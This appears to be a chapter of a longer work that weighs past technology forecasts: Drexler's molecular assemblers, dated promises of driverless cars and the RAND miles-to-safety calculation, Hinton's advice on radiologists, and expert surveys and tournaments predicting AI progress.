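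As with MIT's design for a compact fusion reactor, a physicist can check the calculations but can't work out a date from them. The book discusses routes from existing chemistry to such machines without giving a schedule. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler says that his method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and not what people will do at a particular time. He compares it to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian teacher who showed that rockets could leave the Earth. The comparison is apt, because the analysis Tsiolkovsky published in 1903 was right about rockets, but nobody could have used his equations to predict that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957.

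### How assemblers got a date

Drexler and his colleagues were reluctant to say when assemblers would arrive. According to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, the clearest statement in its first decade came from Drexler in 1994. He said it was conservative for people counting on the benefits to plan on 20 years, and gave a separate estimate for people worried about competitors. Separate estimates make sense for planning, because it is safer to assume a late arrival when waiting for a cure and an early one when worried about a rival. But a reader who saw only "20 years" could easily mistake a cautious planning assumption for a forecast.

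Trends in computer chips supplied another date. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler and two co-authors, quotes Patrick Arnett of IBM as saying that if transistors kept shrinking along the industry's curve, "you end up at the atomic scale at 2020 or so". The book itself called the path and timetable for nanotechnology unpredictable. In 2020 the wires on the most advanced chips were still around 30 nanometres apart, which leaves room for about a hundred atoms. Even if the trend had continued, it would not by itself have produced an assembler, because it measured how finely manufacturers could etch silicon, and an assembler has to build objects molecule by molecule.

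Popular writers were less cautious. In December 2003 Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions for 2009 and 2019 did much worse than he claimed, gave his view of the dispute over assemblers in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003). According to its summary, "by the 2020s, molecular assembly will provide tools to effectively combat poverty," clean up the environment and overcome disease. This forecast adds a date, mass production and several social effects to an argument about whether assemblers are physically possible.

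Editors encouraged the same confusion. *Scientific American* introduced Drexler's article "Machine-Phase Nanotechnology" (2001) by telling readers that a pioneer "predicts that the tiniest robots will revolutionize manufacturing". The confusion may also have affected public spending. The American government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal research, most of it on materials and chemistry. *The New Atlantis* (2004) claimed that politicians who discussed the industrial promise of nanotechnology had Drexler's machines in mind and believed they were investing in them.

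### Smalley's objections and the 2006 review

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a form of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he wrote that the world would "never" see Drexler's robots. He calculated that a single robot placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make some 30 grams of material. Huge numbers of robots would solve that problem, so he relied mainly on two chemical objections. The first was that a machine would have to hold several neighbouring atoms at once to control a reaction, but its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. The second was that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

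Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in which he again pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, which do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do this, but objected that enzymes work in water and so could not make materials such as steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would use mechanical positioning instead of water and enzymes. Smalley thought this brought back the original problem. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which was Drexler's organisation and so not a neutral judge, presented Smalley's point about enzymes as a concession.

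At least in his first article, Smalley ruled out one method and concluded that the goal was impossible, which is the error Gwern finds in Rutherford. His later question was better, because Drexler had not shown experimentally how a machine could control reactions in a dry environment. Neither man gave a date, so investors could not have learned when to expect a product even if one of them had clearly won the debate.

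The US National Research Council then reviewed the subject for Congress in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and considered whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. The committee accepted that people could calculate how such systems might perform, but found that the systems' attainable speed, error rates and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It could not identify the best research path either, and recommended funding experiments to test the theoretical models. The committee neither confirmed that assemblers would work nor ruled them out, and without knowing the path it could not have estimated how long development would take.

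By late 2026 nobody had demonstrated a general-purpose assembler. The 20 years that Drexler mentioned had ended in 2014, though Kurzweil's "by the 2020s" is vague enough to mean as late as the end of 2029. Assemblers have not arrived as early as some readers of Drexler's books expected, but this doesn't prove that his physics was wrong or give a reason to stop thinking that the machines might be possible.

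### The dates for driverless cars

Driverless cars were much closer to being products. In 1987 a German team led by Ernst Dickmanns had a van drive itself 20 kilometres along a public motorway. By 2016 several companies were testing cars on American streets, and their leaders began to announce launch dates.

| Announcement | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BMW, July 2016 | Fully automated cars in production by 2021 | Missed |
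| Ford, August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, in volume for ride services, by 2021 | Missed; Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | By the end of 2017, Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | Missed |
| General Motors, late 2017 | Driverless ride services in big cities in 2019 | Its Cruise unit began in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
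| Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Missed; first paid rides in June 2025, with a safety monitor |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the American roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) keeps a longer list of twenty predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as fulfilled, even late. Brooks is a sceptic who defines "driverless" strictly, but a more generous judge would still find nearly all the dates wrong.

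Musk did offer reasons. Tesla announced in October 2016 that every new car had the hardware for full self-driving, so only the software was unfinished, and customers' cars would supply the data to improve it. In April 2019 Tesla's engineers gave investors a detailed presentation about their new computer chip and how they trained their software. After hearing it, an investor could still not know how often the software failed, how fast the failure rate was falling, or how low it needed to be.

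California published some of that information. Companies testing there had to report "disengagements", in which the driver took over or the system handed control back. For 2016, Google's project, which became Waymo that December, reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,100 miles. Tesla reported 182 in 550 miles, or about one every three miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. If every disengagement would otherwise have been a crash, Google needed a hundredfold improvement to match human drivers, or about seven doublings, and Tesla needed a 170,000-fold improvement, or more than seventeen doublings.

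This comparison is crude because most disengagements would not have led to a crash, companies decided for themselves which ones to report, and Tesla's 550 miles are a tiny sample. It still gave people a good reason to doubt that a Tesla would cross the country alone the following year. But it would have misled anyone who relied on it too heavily. Google had improved about fourfold since its previous report, and at that pace it would have closed the gap by early 2020. Progress then slowed, and in 2020 Waymo reported a disengagement about every 30,000 miles, only a sixfold improvement in four years.

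Some critics relied on reasons outside engineering. Cringely (2019), a technology columnist, predicted in March 2019 that self-driving cars would not arrive that year, whatever Musk said. He recalled that Caterpillar developed a self-driving harvester in the 1990s and, by his account, dropped it only because its lawyers feared liability. His forecast was right, but one case involving a harvester is weak evidence about cars.

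### How many miles would prove that they are safe

The most useful public calculation came from the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. In April 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

Suppose the cars drive *n* miles without killing anyone. If *R* is the chance of getting through any one mile without a death, the confidence *C* that the cars are at least that reliable is

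*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*).

At the human death rate, *R* is 1 − 0.0000000109, and its logarithm is about −0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, ln(1 − 0.95) is about −3.00. Dividing one by the other gives

*n* ≈ 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Cars as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, with only a 5% chance of causing none.

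Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Paddock told the press that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw conclusions about safety, as Fortune (2016) reported. The reason is that, under the formula, cars with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have a 90% chance of covering that distance without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

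Any death makes the distance longer. Kalra and Paddock also give a version of the formula that allows for failures, and the figures below follow from it. The last column assumes that Waymo continues at its mid-2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence | When Waymo would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | July 2026 |
| 1 | 435 million | spring 2027 |
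| 2 | 578 million | early 2028 |
| 3 | 711 million | autumn 2028 |

It would take 8.8 billion miles to measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without an injury could be enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers on injuries, because injuries are far more common than deaths.

A company running about 250 cars continuously could have covered the 275 million miles in five years, but only if its software had been ready at the start, since a major update weakens the evidence from earlier miles. The calculation also was not a forecast of when driverless taxis would appear, because companies needed permission to operate, not statistical proof. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Its cars had driven roughly 20 million miles on public roads by the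 start of that year, mostly with a safety driver. A sceptic who treated RAND's 12.5 years as the minimum wait for driverless taxis would have made the same mistake as people who read a timetable into *Nanosystems*.

### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At its usual pace, it would have passed 275 million about a week later. It has not strictly met RAND's test, which requires a record free of deaths, because a person died in January 2025 when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles counts every death regardless of blame. That rate also covers country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo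 drives mostly in cities.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The difference is too large to be due to chance, although Waymo chose the method of comparison.

Waymo's business has also grown quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and it operated in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, according to Lambert's (2026) *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

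Driverless cars still have serious limits. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for guidance, and during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 so many asked at once that stationary cars blocked junctions. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after cars entered an active construction zone. The Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that Waymo then stopped all freeway rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes it harder for the company to earn a profit.

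Tesla is further behind but has made progress. Its Austin taxis appeared to be running without supervision by August 2026 (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). By the end of September its cars had covered nearly 2 million unsupervised miles (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, 2026). If Waymo kept to its usual pace, it had covered about 320 million by then. In November Tesla opened public rides in Dallas in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026).

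That month Texas listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles registered for driverless operation, though registered cars are not necessarily carrying riders (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). Musk had promised a million such cars by 2020. Their safety is also disputed. In a critical newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues from federal crash reports that Tesla's crashes are rising faster than its mileage.

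Musk's 2016 claim about hardware has proved less accurate than his claim about robotaxis. Tesla has told owners of cars with its third-generation computer, which replaced the one it sold in 2016, that their cars cannot drive unsupervised. It now says newer customer cars may be able to do so from the second quarter of 2027, inside zones that Tesla manages.

Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project before founding a rival company, gave a much better forecast in 2019. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes him as expecting "small-scale deployment" of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50 years. Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars in service by 2024. Like Musk, Urmson had a company to promote, but he gave separate forecasts for the first small services and for general use.

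### Brooks's dated scepticism

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, published several dozen forecasts about cars, AI and space travel and promised to review them every year until 2050. He marked most of them "no earlier than" (NET) a given year, some "by" a given year and some "not in my lifetime", which meant not before 2050.

Brooks based the dates on how far each technology had already come. He considered anything not yet demonstrated in a laboratory a very long way off, even if the physics allowed it, and anything that existed only as a prototype still a long way off. If a version was already in wide use, most of the remaining work was gradual improvement and might not take long. He therefore expected electric cars much sooner than the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules in tubes. This simple form of technical analysis puts technologies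 in a sensible order but can't by itself produce a year such as 2032, and Brooks admitted that it would have made him much too optimistic about the adoption of new internet addresses.

| Forecast from 2018 | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Very likely right; Waymo has 15 markets |
| A driverless taxi in a major city that picks up and drops off anywhere within an area | NET 2032 | Wrong, unless remote help disqualifies Waymo |
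| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Right; the share in 2025 was below 8.5% |
| The next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more often than weekly | 2022 to 2026 | Wrong; both companies have paused flights |

The taxi forecast in the second row is his clearest miss. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked like the one he had described, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He did not mark the forecast wrong, because people sometimes guide the cars remotely. Most people in 2018 probably did expect a driverless car to manage without such help, but passengers can order a car with nobody in it, and remote staff answer questions but do not steer. The forecast is at best half right if judged by what his readers would have understood at the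 time.

He was also generous to himself about language models, counting them as something beyond deep learning when his own account of how they work makes clear that they are a form of it. He readily admits that he did not foresee them. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly. Its total rose from 46 launches to 582 in eight years.

In January 2024 he warned that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Two years later he wrote that popular hype about AI was at its peak. The warning was not strictly false, because he said only that a winter might be near, but anyone who stayed out of the field because of it would have missed two very busy years.

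In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) closed several forecasts in mid-2026, before their dates. He made his 50-city forecast harder for himself by counting services with remote help. He reasoned that Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Even starting from 15 markets, it would have to more than triple, which is still very unlikely. He was less careful about Tesla, which he said in January 2026 was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Tesla's growth since then makes that look premature.

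Most of Brooks's successes have the form "no earlier than", so they could not have failed by being too optimistic. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of sales no earlier than 2027, and this will count as accurate even if they take until 2060. He did take some risk, because events could happen before his dates, and sometimes they did, as with his taxi forecast. But the number of forecasts he got right is weak evidence of whether he can predict when something will happen.

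His yearly reviews are also valuable because anyone can check the original dates and disagree with his marks. There are small discrepancies, such as the first driverless taxi service being dated "NET 2022" in a copy of the 2018 post and "NET 2021" in his 2026 tables. Musk's forecasts survive mainly because reporters and critics kept them. Brooks has interests too, since he runs a company that sells warehouse robots, which he contrasts favourably with Waymo's cars.

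### AI and radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now," referring to the doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would do better than radiologists, although he added that it might take ten. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on many examples. Hinton had helped invent it, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on such networks.

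Hinton could point to a measured trend. In an annual contest to identify objects in photographs, the best programs' error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. Hinton's own students made the largest improvement, in 2012. He argued that a program would surpass radiologists because it could learn from far more scans than a person could ever see. But the contest used photographs of everyday objects, and extending the trend to hospital work required more evidence.

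Some of that evidence already existed. In a 2013 study of three hospitals in Vancouver, radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans, teaching and carrying out procedures. If software took over all of the interpretation and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans. They would need as many as before if the number of scans grew by 56%, or by 22% if the software only halved the interpretation time.

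Reading a scan also turned out to be harder than the contest suggested. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Related programs could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, so the software could use differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals to make its predictions. A radiologist who moves to another hospital has this problem much less.

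Hinton's narrower claim has proved fairly accurate. In January 2020 a Google team reported that its program had outperformed all six radiologists in a test on American mammograms (breast X-rays). In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a trial with more than 80,000 women. With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. By about his five-year date, programs were therefore better than radiologists, or nearly as good, on some tasks, but not on the full range of scans a hospital handles.

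The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists' average income had risen to $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI widely, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. By then, regulators had approved hundreds of AI products for radiology. Mousa cites hospitals' earlier move from film to digital images as a precedent. Radiologists could read scans faster, but doctors ordered many more of them.

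Following Hinton's advice would have worsened a shortage of radiologists. The United States has about 37,000 radiologists and trains roughly 1,000 a year, and training takes five years after medical school. If nobody had started training from 2017 on, no new radiologists would have finished from 2022 on, and by the end of 2026 the country would have had about 5,000 fewer, or 13% of the profession. In a Canadian survey published in 2019, about a sixth of the medical students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that worry about AI had put them off.

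Hinton soon qualified his claim. In 2017 he told the *New Yorker* that radiologists would move from perceptual to more intellectual work, which is quite different from saying that no new radiologists would be needed. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair account of the technology, but his original advice was about how many doctors to train, and timing was essential to that decision. His ten-year date passed in November 2026.

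He knew more about deep learning than almost anyone, but much less about radiologists' daily work. A hospital manager who knew nothing about neural networks could have told him that reading images was only part of the job. But the manager probably couldn't have predicted how good the programs would become at reading mammograms.

### What famous cases cannot show

People still discuss these forecasts because well-known speakers made them and events contradicted them in an interesting way. Like the remarks of Rutherford and Lewyt, they can't show how often such forecasts are right. A chapter built around Urmson's forecast, the Apollo landings and the Covid-19 vaccine would make near-term dates look far more trustworthy. In early 2020, American health officials said that a Covid-19 vaccine might take 12 to 18 months, and many experts thought this too optimistic because vaccines had usually taken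 years. Regulators approved the first ones that December.

Hindsight also affects which analyses seem important. RAND's calculation and the Vancouver study stand out now because they fit what happened. In 2016 a listener would have had to choose between them and many other papers, some of which supported early dates. The California reports show how hard that was, since anyone who extrapolated Google's latest improvement would have expected human-level driving by early 2020.

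We also can't tell from these cases whether better analysis would have produced more accurate dates. Musk might have announced the same dates even if he had read every report, because ambitious dates helped him sell cars and raise money.

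## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI

Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was one expert's opinion. Researchers have since surveyed thousands of AI scientists and run tournaments in which skilled forecasters and specialists predict the same events. Few participants publish a technical analysis, so relying on their answers means trusting their expertise or forecasting skill. Some of these forecasts can now be checked, and most of the ones about AI capabilities predicted slower progress than occurred.

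### Early predictions about AI

AI's first researchers gave the field a reputation for promising too much too soon. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match.

Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often cite a 1965 book for this, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage expects people to keep jobs that involve rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving, or dealing with customers face to face. But Simon's reason was economic. He thought people would keep the work where machines had the smallest advantage, even though they would be technically able to do all of it. The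 technical claim was wrong whether the twenty years began in 1960 or 1965.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted an even bolder prediction from Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The quote may be invented, because Minsky denied having said it and the reporter made other mistakes, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky was certainly an optimist. He had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

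The British mathematician I. J. Good predicted several dates for advances in machine intelligence, and they moved later over time. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over scientific research around 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, 24 years away.

Less famous researchers were more cautious. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years. Almost three quarters of the forecasts had not yet been proven wrong when Grace reviewed the survey in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015).

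Public predictions were much more optimistic than the survey responses. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes six public predictions made before 1980, all of them for human-level AI in less than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is 1 in 64. The survey is good evidence that strong optimism was a minority view by 1972, but it can't show what ordinary researchers believed in 1960, before the early projects disappointed them.

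### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Famous quotations aren't a fair sample, so Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these dates.

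Armstrong first had to turn each prediction into a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. This was difficult because "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date. AI Impacts, a research group that later edited the collection, points out that taking the midpoint could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala found that AI predictions clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) in that range. A date about twenty years away is convenient because it is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough that nobody can prove it wrong for most of a career. They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' and like the 15 predictions that had already failed.

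Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record whether a person was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

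Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build AGI gave dates similar to those of futurists and earlier than those of other AI researchers, but it isn't clear that knowledge explains the difference. They may have seen promising results, or they may have entered the field because they already expected AGI soon. The groups are also small. In AI Impacts' edited version, which keeps 65 predictions, only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers made theirs after 2000.

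The predictions are also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts looked for a correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If people wanted AI within their lifetimes, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, but the correlation was almost zero (−0.017). Neither test supported the theory, although forecasters may still be too hopeful for other reasons.

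The edited collection also covers a comparison by AI Impacts of public statements about AI timelines with surveys of similar people. The surveys tended to give dates about a decade later, as people with something exciting to say are more likely to speak up. However, about half the surveys gave roughly the same dates as the statements.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can reach people who would never volunteer a prediction. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 352 replied. The survey took 12 minutes. The researchers asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better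 and more cheaply.

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. The latest round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The table gives the year by which each event has a 50% chance of happening, according to the respondents' combined forecasts.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
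| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The survey questions stayed nearly the same (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so new wording doesn't explain why the forecast dates moved. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Researchers were right to take new evidence into account, but a shift of 13 years in little more than a year suggests that many of them lacked firm reasons for their 2022 forecasts.

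The two columns are also inconsistent. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the same for every occupation. The date for occupations therefore can't be later than the date for tasks, but in the 2024 survey it was 56 years later.

The survey assigned the questions at random, so differences of opinion among respondents can't explain this. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* also quotes the instructions for the occupation question, which told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people picture surgeons and judges, while "every task" makes them picture a list of tests. The researchers who ran the survey say the reason is unclear.

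Forecasts also depended on a smaller difference in wording, whether respondents named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening or gave its chance of happening by a particular year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. In 2016, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Respondents with more citations or longer careers did not give clearly different forecasts.

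A single median date leaves out most of this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and suggests reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range reflects the answers better than the single date 2047 does, but it is too wide to help someone choose a career.

It is also unclear whose opinion the surveys measure. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in such venues. Those researchers know the newest systems best, but they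 also benefit most from optimistic forecasts.

### The milestones that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast for 2042 yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as translating languages, folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones that could be judged at the time. The experts had predicted six too early and six too late, and the errors were mostly small. They expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, the year Asterisk gives for the achievement. This is a surprisingly good record for experts who spent 12 minutes on the whole survey.

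Respondents to a 2016 survey thought AI would need about 34 years, until 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. DeepSeek ran the test itself on an exam that was already public, which is weaker evidence than a supervised sitting, but the 2050 forecast now looks about 25 years too late.

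### A tournament between experts and superforecasters

Few AI researchers have any training in forecasting. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. If accurate forecasting is a general skill, they might predict AI progress better than AI researchers do.

In an early test, professional forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid them to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best program then got about 7%. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022.

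In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. They worked for four months, through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that helped others forecast better. These forecasters put far more thought into their answers than people filling in a 12-minute survey.

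The superforecasters gave AGI about a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The organisers named the philosopher Nick Bostrom to judge whether it had arrived. Those dates are still ahead, but several questions about test results have come due. In September 2025 the institute published the probabilities that the two groups had given to progress at least as fast as actually occurred.

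| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

A perfectly calibrated group would average about 50% here, not 100%, because progress would beat its middle estimate half the time and fall short half the time. If the four questions were independent, such a group would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. The questions aren't independent, since better language models raised all the scores together, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones and are weaker evidence than those odds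 suggest.

The typical superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2035, and the typical expert expected it around 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, so knowledge of the field seems to have helped. Across the whole tournament, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, two technologies that were struggling, so they didn't underestimate AI's accelerating progress simply because they were pessimistic about every technology.

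### A panel that answers every month

A forecast made in 2022 is poor evidence of what people believe today, so in 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as including computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their answers with those of the general public. At launch, the panel had 339 experts, and 60 superforecasters answered alongside them.

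FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides an early check on the experts' forecasts. When the first results came out in late 2025, 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, or solve nearly all of its problems, by the end of 2030. Epoch declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026. It had corrected errors in many of the problems that June, so the experts had been forecasting a slightly different test, but the correction probably explains only a small part of the gap of over four years.

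LEAP also shows how easily people can misread a survey. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute reworded the result after a critic who writes as titotal objected.

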